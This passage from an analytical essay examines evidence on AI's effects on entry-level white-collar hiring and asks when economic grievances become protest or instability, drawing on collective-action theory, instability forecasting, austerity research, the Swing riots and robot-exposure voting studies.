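American projections made without that assumption point to a shortage of workers. *The US Economy Needs 5.25 Million Additional Workers* (Georgetown University Center on Education and the Workforce, 2025) projects that 18.4 million experienced workers with education beyond high school will retire from 2024 through 2032, and that only 13.8 million similarly educated young people will replace them. AI could therefore remove several million of these jobs without creating an overall surplus of workers, provided that it removed them in occupations with shortages. But it might instead remove jobs in a field such as marketing,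 where graduates may already face heavy competition, while hospitals remained short of nurses.

### Jobs that never open

So far, the evidence that AI is closing careers is strongest for the youngest workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) analyzed monthly payroll records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed work, after accounting for firm-wide changes. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were concentrated where AI replaces work rather than assists with it, and they remained when technology firms were excluded.

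A relative decline doesn't show how many jobs disappeared. The 16 percent figure could mean that the number of exposed jobs fell by 16 percent while other jobs held steady, or that it didn't change while other jobs grew by 19 percent. Either way, a young person entering an exposed occupation is worse off than one entering a less exposed occupation.

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the group RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that this trend would have led to 33.4 million jobs, compared with the actual total of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude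 that the shortfall comes mostly from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

This estimate depends heavily on the projected trend. The gap would disappear if, even without AI, white-collar employment would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 than before. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may have contributed. The fall of 700,000 doesn't rely on a projection, but these causes could explain part of it too.

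Timing is another reason for doubt. The Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026) says that entry-level postings in New York fell by about 37 percent between 2022 and 2024. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and few companies could have reorganized their hiring around it immediately. Nationally, the more recent decline is much smaller. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021. In the economy as a whole, that share barely changed.

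The supply of graduates also plays a part. The economist Gad Levanon, quoted in BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*, thinks employers see little reason to train graduates for work they expect to automate. But he also thinks the number of young people with degrees is growing faster than the number of jobs that require one. A report covered in Hale's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (2026) concludes that AI isn't the main or only cause of graduate unemployment.

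*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), by two researchers at the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no effect on employment. But in the occupations where people use AI most, real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent after 2023. The drop was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners saw no significant effect.

Edlich and Slok's result on employment can be consistent with the payroll study. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8 percent of an occupation, a 16 percent fall in their employment lowers the total by only 1.3 percent, which is easy to miss. The results on pay are harder to reconcile, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted mainly through hiring rather than pay. If Edlich and Slok are right, AI is currently hurting low-paid workers more than would-be elites, and the theory of surplus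 elites applies less well.

In surveys, few people say AI has cost them a job. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Around 6 percent said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion. A graduate whose application went unanswered can't know whether AI was the reason, so she isn't counted when a survey asks about lost jobs.

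AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in exposed occupations, but nobody knows how much of the 1.5 million it explains. The political effect may not depend on the true share, because graduates who can't find work may blame AI for a drop in hiring that interest rates caused, just as residents may blame a data center for a higher power bill.

Reduced hiring also produces a different kind of grievance from layoffs. Staff who are laid off together know each other, and may have a union and a common employer to confront. People who were never hired would have worked for hundreds of different employers, and each may think the failure was personal. But many of them know each other from university, have time to spare and have few dependents, which could make it easier for them to organize.

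Some people leave threatened careers before they lose their jobs. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) describes a software engineer who joined a city police force because AI had taken the fun out of coding and he no longer felt secure in corporate work. In Huntington's terms, he found a mobility opportunity, so his frustration didn't become political. Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants the government to create more of these opportunities. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to fund jobs in caregiving, education and public services, and would prioritize this over cash payments to people who lose work.

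Changing occupations is hard. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers may need to leave declining occupations over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending partly on how quickly employers automate. Only one in seven of these workers could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining, and about 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential or certification.

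### The same losses over 30 years and over 5

*How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes scenarios from Anthropic, including one in which a fifth of American white-collar jobs disappear within four years. A fifth of the current 31.9 million jobs is about 6.4 million. Suppose AI removes that many in total, in equal steps, over either 30 years or 5, and nothing else changes the number of jobs.

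If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of white-collar workers, or 800,000 people, retire each year. For the whole economy, The Washington Times (2024) reports a Georgetown projection of 18.5 million job openings a year through 2031, most of them to replace people who retire or change occupation.

| | Over 30 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| White-collar jobs removed each year | 213,000 | 1.28 million |
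| As a share of white-collar retirements | 27% | 160% |
| Retirees' jobs still open to newcomers each year | About 585,000 | None |
| Workers who lose their jobs before retirement each year | None | About 480,000 |
| Jobs removed as a share of all American job openings | 1.2% | 6.9% |

On the slow path, employers can avoid layoffs by leaving about one in four retirees' jobs unfilled. On the fast path, they would have to dismiss 2.4 million people even if they hired no newcomers for five years. That hiring freeze would also shut four million young people out of the jobs they had trained for, and both groups would be looking for work at the same time.

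The 18.5 million job openings that make even the fast path look manageable include work in kitchens, warehouses and hospitals, often in other regions or at lower pay. A 55-year-old payroll clerk can't take most of these jobs, and a law graduate may see taking one as a defeat. The calculation also spreads the losses evenly over time. If employers made most of their cuts in a recession, there would be fewer openings just when people needed them.

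The decline so far is closer to the slow path. The economy has lost 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023, or about 200,000 a year, and AI may not have caused all of that loss. Even if the full shortfall of 1.5 million had developed since then, the rate would be about 430,000 a year, a third of the fast path's rate and roughly half the number of annual retirements. At that rate, employers could make almost all of the reduction in office staff by not hiring, which is what they seem to be doing.

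Students would have the least time to adjust. Someone who begins a four-year degree at the start of the slow path graduates when 13 percent of the job losses have happened and can still pick a different first job. On the fast path, 80 percent of the losses have happened by graduation, and the student may have borrowed money to train for one of the jobs that disappeared.

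## What turns grievance into collective action

Most people who feel wronged do nothing about it. Many people expect AI's gains to be shared unfairly, but holding that opinion takes no time and carries no risk, while joining a march takes at least an afternoon and rioting can lead to prison.

The economist Mancur Olson showed in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people may stay home even when they all want the same thing, which is known as the *free-rider problem*. Suppose 10,000 office workers in the imaginary region want the government to pay them $1,000 each, and every additional marcher raises the chance of success by 1 in 10,000. A clerk who gives up $150 in pay to march adds ten cents to her own expected payment ($1,000 ÷ 10,000). She adds $1,000 to the group's total expected payment, but nearly all of that goes to other people, and she would be paid anyway if they succeeded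 without her. If everyone reasons like this, nobody marches, though all of them would gain if everyone did.

Free-riding is less of a problem in small groups whose members each have a lot at stake. For example, 50 households might each expect a data center to take $20,000 off the value of their home. If each household that joins the campaign raises the chance of stopping the project by one percentage point, joining is worth $200 to that household, which may well justify an evening at a council meeting. Large groups usually have to offer their members something extra, such as the legal help that unions provide.

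Olson's reasoning predicts less protest than occurs, since people join marches so large that one more person makes no difference. In-Mind's *Complementing Individualism with The Social Identity Approach* contrasts his reasoning with a newer view, in which a shared identity lets relatively powerless people think and act as a group. A clerk who marches because she identifies with her town may not consider whether her presence will affect the outcome.

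### Money, openings and the way out

By the 1970s, many sociologists had concluded that grievances are too common to explain protest. In *resource mobilization* theory, which John McCarthy and Mayer Zald set out in 1977, movements grow when they have money, organizers, meeting places and members with time to spare. Clerks with a union are therefore more likely to act than equally angry clerks without one. The union already has their phone numbers, a strike fund and someone whose job is to call meetings. The theory is worse at explaining why people with almost no resources sometimes revolt.

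Other researchers emphasized *political opportunity*, meaning how open or vulnerable the authorities are to pressure. In 1973, the political scientist Peter Eisinger found that protest in American cities was most common where local government was partly open to outsiders. Where government is very open, people can get what they want by asking, and where it is closed, protest looks hopeless or dangerous.

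Goldstone, Bates and colleagues make a similar argument about revolutions in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). Most countries have discontented people who could fight, but the state is almost always far stronger. Rebels can keep going when quarrels within the elite paralyze the government. So a fast transition would be more dangerous if it divided politicians, business owners and generals over who should control AI.

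In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman, who also described the tunnel effect, wrote that people unhappy with a company, organization or country can leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and try to change it, which he called *voice*. Those who can leave most easily are often the people who would have organized the protest. If the imaginary region's most capable young people move to the city, they take their anger and skills with them.

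In a fast transition, employers everywhere could cut the same jobs, leaving a payroll clerk with nowhere better to go. She might protest instead of leaving, or she might give up.

Leaving doesn't always weaken protest. In 1989, thousands of East Germans left through Hungary, which exposed their government's weakness, and demonstrations at home grew. Hirschman later concluded that emigration and protest had reinforced each other in East Germany.

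### Identity, injustice and the belief that action works

These theories compare groups, cities and countries, but psychologists have also studied why some individuals join in while others in the same situation do not. *Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combines three explanations. People are more likely to act if they identify with the disadvantaged group, if they think it has suffered an injustice, and if they believe that acting together will work (*efficacy*). In the model, identity encourages action both directly and by strengthening the sense of injustice and efficacy.

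"Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action" combined 182 results from earlier research to test three predictors of collective action: a sense of injustice, a belief that acting together can work, and identification with a group. Each had a medium-sized effect, even after accounting for the other two. Feeling angry about an injustice predicted action better than merely noticing it. Identifying with a movement predicted action better than identifying with a category of people, so a clerk's attachment to her union should matter more than her sense of being a clerk.

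Agostini and van Zomeren (2021), in *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model*, updated the analysis with 1,235 results from 123,707 people and added moral conviction as a fourth motive. Agostini and van Zomeren's supplement gives the correlations separately for what people intended and what they did, and for nonviolent and violent action:

| Motive | Intention to act | Actual or reported behavior | Nonviolent action | Measures that include violence |
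|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Injustice | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Efficacy | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Moral conviction | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Three of the four motives are clearly more weakly linked to behavior than to intentions. A sense of injustice accounts for about 6 percent of the differences in what people do, compared with 15 percent of the differences in what they intend. Many more people will tell a pollster they would protest over AI than will turn up. Still, Van Zomeren and colleagues cite a study in which Dutch farmers' stated willingness to join demonstrations and blockades was a good predictor of whether they did so over the next two years.

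The evidence on violence is much thinner, with 11 to 25 results for each motive, and the difference for efficacy could be due to chance. As with the research on relative deprivation, few of the studies can show cause and effect. The research is also heavily Western. Only 29 of the 264 results on identity in the main analysis came from countries coded as non-Western, 7 of them from China, so the table may be a poor guide to how people behave in an autocracy.

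Most of this research concerns minorities or other disadvantaged groups, but AI could turn a broad section of the public against its own government. The closest parallel is the pandemic. In *Mobilising IDEAS in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Lalot, Marinthe and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,536 people in Scotland, Wales and the English county of Kent in October 2020 about opposing the government's restrictions. People who thought the government's actions had left the public worse off were more willing to act, and feeling personally worse off mattered much less.

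In the survey, which measured only intentions, anger led people to intend to act mainly through a belief that radical change was necessary. Lalot and colleagues suggest that people may come to believe this more readily when the government has a large majority and the next election is years away. If so, the timing of elections matters in a fast transition, because five years of job losses could occur between two elections.

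### How one person can stop a riot

Whether a person joins in also depends on how many others already have. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives each person a *threshold*, the number of others who must join before that person does. In a riot, an instigator with a threshold of 0 will break a window alone, while someone with a threshold of 90, who has more to lose or less to gain, waits until enough others have joined that arrest is unlikely.

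In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a different threshold from 0 to 99, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the instigator breaks a window but nobody joins, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

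The general rule is short:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F gives the share whose threshold is at or below r(t). If 60 percent are rioting now, everyone with a threshold of 60 percent or less will be rioting a moment later. The riot stops growing when the two shares are equal.

Sudden jumps also happen with more realistic crowds. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ, is just under 12.2, about six people riot. When it is slightly higher, nearly all 100 do. A poll that measured only average anger would get the same result for both crowds.

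Friendships can also affect whether someone joins a riot. Consider a man who will join only if at least 50 percent of a crowd has joined. If 48 of 100 people have joined and all are strangers, he stays out. But if he gives friends twice the weight of strangers, and 15 of his 20 friends are among the 48, he in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120 people, or 52.5 percent, and joins. This is one reason a layoff at a single office could be more likely to cause unrest than the same number of job losses spread across a country.

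The model also implies that knowing how thresholds are distributed in a population is not enough to predict whether a particular crowd will riot. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, 37 percent of them will contain no instigator. Another 14 percent will have one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of the crowds will produce no riot or a single rioter, while some of the others will produce a large riot.

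Forecasts of unrest can be more reliable for a whole country than for a single town. Granovetter discusses research on American racial disorders between 1961 and 1968, in which the size of a city's Black population predicted riots far better than local conditions did. He suggested that larger communities had more incidents that could set off a riot. If each incident has a 10 percent chance of becoming a riot, a place with one incident has a 90 percent chance of staying calm, but a place with ten has only a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At the same odds, if AI led to 50 such incidents across 50 towns, a riot somewhere would be almost certain, though nobody could predict where.

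Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated crowds in which people sometimes joined too early or held back too long. These errors removed most of the unpredictability in the crowds' behavior, because when too few people had joined to meet anyone else's threshold, somebody usually joined anyway, which let others follow.

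Chance behavior can also start a protest in a group with no instigator, and this is more likely in larger groups. Macy and Evtushenko think it may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. The absence of one person is therefore more likely to stop a small crowd from protesting than to stop a mass movement. Neither model has been fitted to protests over AI.

### Which countries break down

Researchers who forecast instability for whole countries look for conditions that came before past crises, rather than at individual motives. Goldstone and colleagues did this for the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. They counted civil wars, genocides, collapses of central government and major retreats from democracy as instability, in countries with more than 500,000 people. They didn't count riots and mass protests on their own, so their model forecasts the most severe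 kinds of instability.

They found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003. For each of the 117 with usable data, they compared the country two years beforehand with three countries in the same region that stayed stable. Four conditions were enough to classify about 80 percent of the cases correctly:

| Condition two years earlier | Compared with | Odds of instability |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 36.9 times |
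| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 times |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 times |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 times, which could be due to chance |
| Armed conflict in at least four neighboring countries | Fewer than four | 22 times |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | Low infant mortality (25th percentile) | 6.6 times |
| State discrimination against a minority | None | 1.9 times |

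A partial democracy chooses its leader in competitive elections, but either the elections are not fully free and fair or people can't take part in politics in a well-organized way. Factionalism means polarized blocs pursue narrow interests and refuse to compromise, as in Thailand before the 2006 coup. The figure of 36.9 could plausibly be anywhere from 13.5 to 101, but even the low end is a large increase.

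The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the measure of factionalism partly reflects low-level violence, so Goldstone and colleagues might be using violence to predict violence. They responded by adding separate measures of unrest to the model, and the effect of factionalism hardly changed.

Goldstone and colleagues also tested the model on the years from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data for each forecast. Of the 21 crises in that period, 18 occurred in countries they had ranked in the riskiest fifth. But that fifth also included 233 cases in which no crisis followed two years later. A high-risk country therefore had about a 7 percent chance of a crisis in the year of the forecast (18 ÷ 251), compared with 0.3 percent for the rest. The model is useful for deciding which countries to watch, but it doesn't reliably predict a crisis in any one of them. According to *The Future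 is a Moving Target*, its accuracy varies considerably over time and was highest in the period used for this test.

Inequality, recession, inflation and ethnic diversity added nothing once the four conditions were in the model. Taken at face value, this means a wide gap between AI's winners and losers wouldn't raise the risk of breakdown by itself. But inequality could raise that risk indirectly, by making politics more factional or elections less fair, and this would appear in the model as an effect of the type of government.

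Rich democracies start from a low risk, but some have had crises that meet the definition, including the fall of France's Fourth Republic in 1958 and the conflict in Northern Ireland from 1971. AI would probably have to weaken a rich democracy's institutions considerably before the country's risk resembled that of a factional partial democracy.

### Cuts, compensation and unrest

Governments can make unrest more or less likely by how they spend money. Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy* (2020), studied 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008. They added up demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions, using a dataset drawn from *The New York Times*. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 of these incidents a year when spending was rising. Small cuts made no difference, but the average was 2.7 when the government cut spending by more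 than 3 percent of national output, and about 4 when it cut at least 5 percent.

A weak economy could cause both the cuts and the unrest, so the researchers controlled for economic growth. With the economy shrinking by 2 percent, deepening the cut from 1 to 10 percent of output raised the predicted number of incidents from 0.11 to 0.72 a year for every 10 million people. With the cut held at 1 percent, deepening the slump from 2 to 10 percent raised the number only from 0.11 to 0.27.

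The size of the effect is very uncertain. In the basic analysis, a cut of 2.5 percent of output added 0.16 incidents per 10 million people, or about one more a year in a country of 60 million. Ponticelli and Voth then isolated the cuts that governments seemed to make because neighboring countries had recently made them, and found that a cut of the same size added 1.7 incidents per 10 million people, or about ten a year in the same country. They suggest the basic estimate is too low because governments avoid cuts when they fear unrest. The larger estimate depends on neighbors' cuts affecting unrest only through a country's own policy, which may not be true when countries trade heavily with each other.

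In the data, tax increases had little or no effect on unrest. This matters because AI could reduce pay, the income that governments tax most heavily. If taxes on pay bring in 20 percent of national output, and pay falls by 15 percent while output stays the same, the government loses revenue equal to 3 percent of output. On this evidence, taxing AI profits to fill the gap would be less likely to cause unrest than cutting services. But the tax increases in the data weren't aimed at a few companies that could relocate, so a tax on AI profits might raise less than the government expected.

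Ponticelli and Voth found the link between cuts and unrest only in full democracies, but they had far fewer observations of other governments. In the 2011 version of their paper, autocracies and democracies reacted to cuts in broadly similar ways, so it is still unclear whether the link holds in autocracies.

If cuts provoke unrest, compensation might prevent it. The direct evidence is encouraging but, like the research on fuel prices and public spending, comes mostly from poorer countries. In *Can States Buy Peace?* (2012), Zeynep Taydas and Dursun Peksen found that civil conflict was less likely to begin where governments spent more on welfare. Calmer countries may also find it easier to build welfare systems, so this comparison can't establish that welfare spending prevents conflict.

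A study of India measures the effect of compensation more directly. Poor monsoons there used to lead to more insurgent violence because they reduced farm incomes. In *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?* (2020), Thiemo Fetzer found that this link weakened after the government guaranteed rural households 100 days of paid work a year. The program was in place before each bad harvest, so people didn't have to wait for politicians to react. A country preparing for AI could likewise pass its compensation laws before layoffs begin.

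Compensation can also miss the people who need it. Wage insurance can't help a graduate who never got a first job, because she has no earlier wage to insure, and unemployment benefits usually require a work history. If AI mainly reduces hiring, a government could pay generously and still leave out many of the young people most likely to protest.

If the government pays only after people riot, it may calm the rioters, but it also shows everyone else that rioting works. In the 2011 version of their study, Ponticelli and Voth found that governments quickly reversed spending cuts when unrest followed.

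### Whom people blame

Van Zomeren and colleagues distinguish between *structural* disadvantages, such as long-standing discrimination, and *incidental* ones, such as a new tax or a proposed plant nearby. In their analysis, a sense of injustice and a belief that action would succeed predicted collective action better for incidental disadvantages than for structural ones. A sudden, specific problem is more likely to make people angry, and it looks easier to fix. People may come to accept a lasting disadvantage as normal.

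A proposed data center is an incidental disadvantage. It has an owner, an address and a date on which the council will vote, and residents can win by persuading a handful of officials. When a claims office closes, the staff can also see who is responsible, and they know each other. English farm laborers in the Swing riots of 1830 likewise had a visible target, the threshing machines, which they could break.

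A job that an employer never advertises has none of these features. Nobody can list the people who would have been hired, and even the employer may not know how much AI affected the decision.

People can still blame somebody, rightly or wrongly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that reactions to AI will depend on how people interpret it as well as on what it does. He criticizes scenarios in which society slides gradually toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and thinks that merely expecting very advanced AI could cause serious conflict before it arrives. His argument is theoretical, but it suggests how scattered losses could become a common cause. A politician or a union could give jobless graduates a shared name, a sense of how many they are, and an opponent, possibly the wrong one, such as immigrants.

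The grievances that are easiest to organize around may therefore be the least threatening to the country. The 50 households near the data center can win their vote and stop organizing. Missing jobs affect far more people in far more places, but those people are much harder to bring together. A national crisis would be more likely if the two groups organized together, or if a wave of layoffs suddenly made the hidden losses visible.

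In an autocracy, people may hide their opinions, and surveillance can deter them from organizing, so the government and its opponents may both underestimate how many would join a protest once it began. People may also find it easier to decide whom to blame, because a government that directs the adoption of AI can't easily shift the blame to private companies.

The table's second column shows how strong the general evidence is that each of these conditions makes collective action or instability more likely. The other columns are judgments about AI, since hardly anyone has tested these theories on it. A weak democracy here means one with competitive elections but unreliable courts, parties or vote counts.

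| Condition | Strength of evidence | Rich democracy | Weak democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who lose out share an identity | Fairly strong for protest, weaker for violence | Near data centers and in some professions; not yet among jobless graduates | Likely where losses follow ethnic or regional lines | Possible, but the state restricts independent groups |
| They think their group has suffered an injustice | Fairly strong for protest, weaker for violence | Plausible, since many expect AI's gains to be unfair | Plausible | Hard to know, because people may hide their views |
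| They believe that action will work | Fairly strong for protest | Yes for local decisions, less so for AI as a whole | Mixed | Usually not, but this can change quickly |
| They have organizers and money | Moderate | Yes for professionals and union members, less so for most clerks | Often through party or ethnic networks | Rarely outside state control |
| They can't easily leave | Mixed, since departures can also encourage protest | True of many clerks, and of more people in a fast transition | True of the poor; skilled people may emigrate | Depends on border controls and savings |
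| They have someone to blame | Moderate | Yes for data centers and layoffs, no for missing jobs | Similar, with more blame for the government | The state, if it directs AI adoption |
| They can see others joining | Sound in theory, little tested | Yes | Usually | Often not, so unrest may come as a surprise |
| The government cuts spending | Moderate, but the size of the effect is uncertain | Possible if AI reduces taxes on pay | More likely if the government can't borrow | Possible, but studies disagree about the effect |
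| Elections are flawed and politics is factional | Strong for civil war and the collapse of democracy | Some are polarized, but their elections still work | Yes in many | Doesn't apply to full autocracies; partial ones are at higher risk |

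## How labor-saving technology has changed riots and votes

The best-measured violent reaction to machines that replaced workers was the Swing riots, which took place in England between 1830 and 1832 and were named after an imaginary leader, Captain Swing. Farm workers and rural craftsmen set fires, looted, broke machines and attacked the authorities in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties.

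The rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. Laborers had threshed by hand in winter, beating the crop with a hinged stick called a flail to separate the grain from its husks, and the work provided up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but early models were expensive and unreliable, so few farmers bought one until prices fell after 1810. A horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much as by hand, so a farmer who used to employ ten men for the winter might need only two. A water-driven machine let each worker thresh about ten times as much.

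Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines helped cause the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, placed by people selling or leasing farms and by manufacturers who listed their customers. They added machines recorded in official farm surveys, then compared where the machines were with where riots happened across 9,674 parishes (small local districts).

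Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent of those with at least one. Each additional machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, after the researchers accounted for population density, the share of people working in agriculture, the distance to the first riot and other factors. That is a large difference, since the average parish had 0.31 riots.

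Most riots nevertheless happened in parishes with no recorded machine, because only about 5 percent of parishes had one on record. These percentages imply riots in about 1,250 parishes without a recorded machine and about 130 with one. Some of the 1,250 certainly had machines, since rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes and newspaper advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them.

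The riots had other causes besides machines. The harvest of 1830 was poor, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. Parishes near Elham, the Kent village where the riots began, had more unrest than distant ones, which suggests that people were more likely to riot when others nearby already had. There wasn't enough data to account for discontent over poor relief or Irish immigration.

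### What the soil reveals

A simple comparison of parishes can understate the machines' effect on riots if farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. It can overstate the effect if something else, such as harsh landlords, led to both machines and riots.

Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for an *instrument*, something that affected whether farmers bought machines but had no other connection with rioting. They chose heavy, clay-rich soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on most of Britain's clay soils, so farmers there had less reason to buy one.

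Parishes with only heavy soil had 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots than parishes with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through machines, each machine caused about 6.5 riots (0.214 ÷ 0.033).

This is more than 15 times the simple estimate, and machines missing from the records probably explain much of the difference. Newspapers captured only 11 percent of the machines in parishes where rioters attacked them. If the records were that incomplete everywhere, 6.5 riots per recorded machine would be about 0.7 riots per actual machine. The evidence that machines contributed to the riots is therefore much better than the evidence on how many riots each one caused.

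The researchers found that heavy-soil parishes were similar to other parishes in population density, occupations, spending on poor relief and land under cereals. Soil also had no clear relationship with unrest before 1830, when fewer farmers had machines.

The instrument could still fail if wheat growing itself made riots more likely. A poor harvest, for example, may have hurt laborers in wheat areas more than elsewhere, even on farms that still threshed by hand. The check on earlier unrest can't rule this out, because the newspapers yielded only 679 usable incidents from 1758 to 1829, too few to detect a modest difference in unrest between soil types. The poor relief figures cover only 1,251 parishes.

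A small flaw would also change the estimate a lot, because the difference in machines is so small. If wheat growing directly accounted for 0.05 of the 0.214 riots, the estimate would fall from 6.5 riots per recorded machine to about 5. It would fall to zero only if wheat growing directly accounted for all 0.214.

### Where laborers had other options

Laborers who lost their winter work could protest or look for another job. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes into two halves by distance from 15 manufacturing centers. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the nearer half as in the farther half, presumably because laborers there could move to town for work.

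The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. Before enclosure, many laborers kept a cow or some sheep on the commons, which gave them something to live on when wages stopped. Both results are only suggestive because they rely on simple comparisons, as soil was too weak a predictor of machines within these smaller groups of parishes. But they fit the idea of adaptive capacity, since a claims clerk could fall back on savings or other nearby employers, much as a farm laborer could fall back on a cow or a nearby mill town.

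Threshing differed from the work that AI threatens in ways that made riots more likely. It was the main source of winter income for the largest group of workers in most English counties, and they lost it quickly. The machines created few skilled jobs, because women and boys could operate them with horses. The Swing riots are a better guide to the imaginary region than to most real places, because few real places depend as heavily on vulnerable office jobs.

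### Soldiers, judges and voters

The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of 244 English constituencies and found that voters who had experienced violence nearby were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The Great Reform Act of 1832 then gave more men the vote, though not the farm laborers who had rioted.

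The riots may also have discouraged the use of new machines. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reports that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas where the riots took place. The abstract of the published version omits this finding, perhaps for length or because the evidence was weaker. Even if the slowdown was real, the riots may not have caused it, since cheap labor would also have given farmers less reason to buy machines.

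The main result also changed between versions. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) cites the 2017 version for the claim that riots were about 50 percent more likely where farmers had adopted machines. In the published version, the figure is about 90 percent.

The Luddites, textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1813, had less success. The government sent 12,000 troops against them, more than the Duke of Wellington took to the Peninsular War against Napoleon in 1808. By Frey and colleagues' account, the Luddites achieved nothing beyond forcing this deployment. The government considered machines vital to Britain's position in trade and took an increasingly hard line against anyone who tried to stop their use.

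Workers had good reason to be angry. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent but real wages rose by only 14 percent. Working hours rose by 20 percent, so real hourly pay fell by about 5 percent (1.14 ÷ 1.20 = 0.95). This lasted two generations, but large-scale machine breaking came in short bursts, so low pay alone can't explain when people rioted.

Workers also sent Parliament many petitions against machines, but few workers could vote. Frey and colleagues ask whether the Industrial Revolution could have happened if they had been able to vote.

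### Robots and the 2016 election

Workers in today's democracies can vote, and researchers have looked for the effects of automation in election results. Frey and colleagues studied industrial robots, the programmable machines that weld, assemble and pack goods in factories. To estimate each area's exposure to robots, they took each industry's share of local jobs, multiplied it by the national increase in robots per thousand workers in that industry between 2011 and 2015, and added up the results. If robots per thousand workers rose by 10 in car manufacturing and not at all elsewhere, an area with 10 percent of its jobs in car plants would score 1 (0.10 × 10), and one with 2 percent would score 0.2.

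They then compared these scores with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections. The share rose about 1.3 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. The difference shrank to about 0.4 points when they compared counties within the same state and accounted for demographics, industry, imports from China and other factors.

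Other local changes may have affected both robot adoption and votes, so the researchers recalculated exposure using each area's mix of industries in 1980, long before the election. This raised the estimate to about 0.9 points. A similar check based on European robot use gave a much larger but very imprecise estimate.

Using the estimate of 0.9 points, Frey and colleagues calculated what would have happened if exposure to robots had hardly increased before the election. In that scenario, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency, though her margin in Pennsylvania would have been only 0.01 points. With the smaller estimate of 0.4 points, she would have gained only Michigan and still lost. Donald Trump won all three states by less than 1 percentage point, so almost anything that helped him could have decided the result.

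### Robots and the European radical right

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) measures how exposed individual voters in western Europe were to robots. A worker who lost a factory job to a robot may now be a security guard, so his current job would wrongly suggest that robots had not affected him. The paper therefore estimates which jobs someone with his background would probably have had in his region before robots spread, and combines this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast his country was adopting robots.

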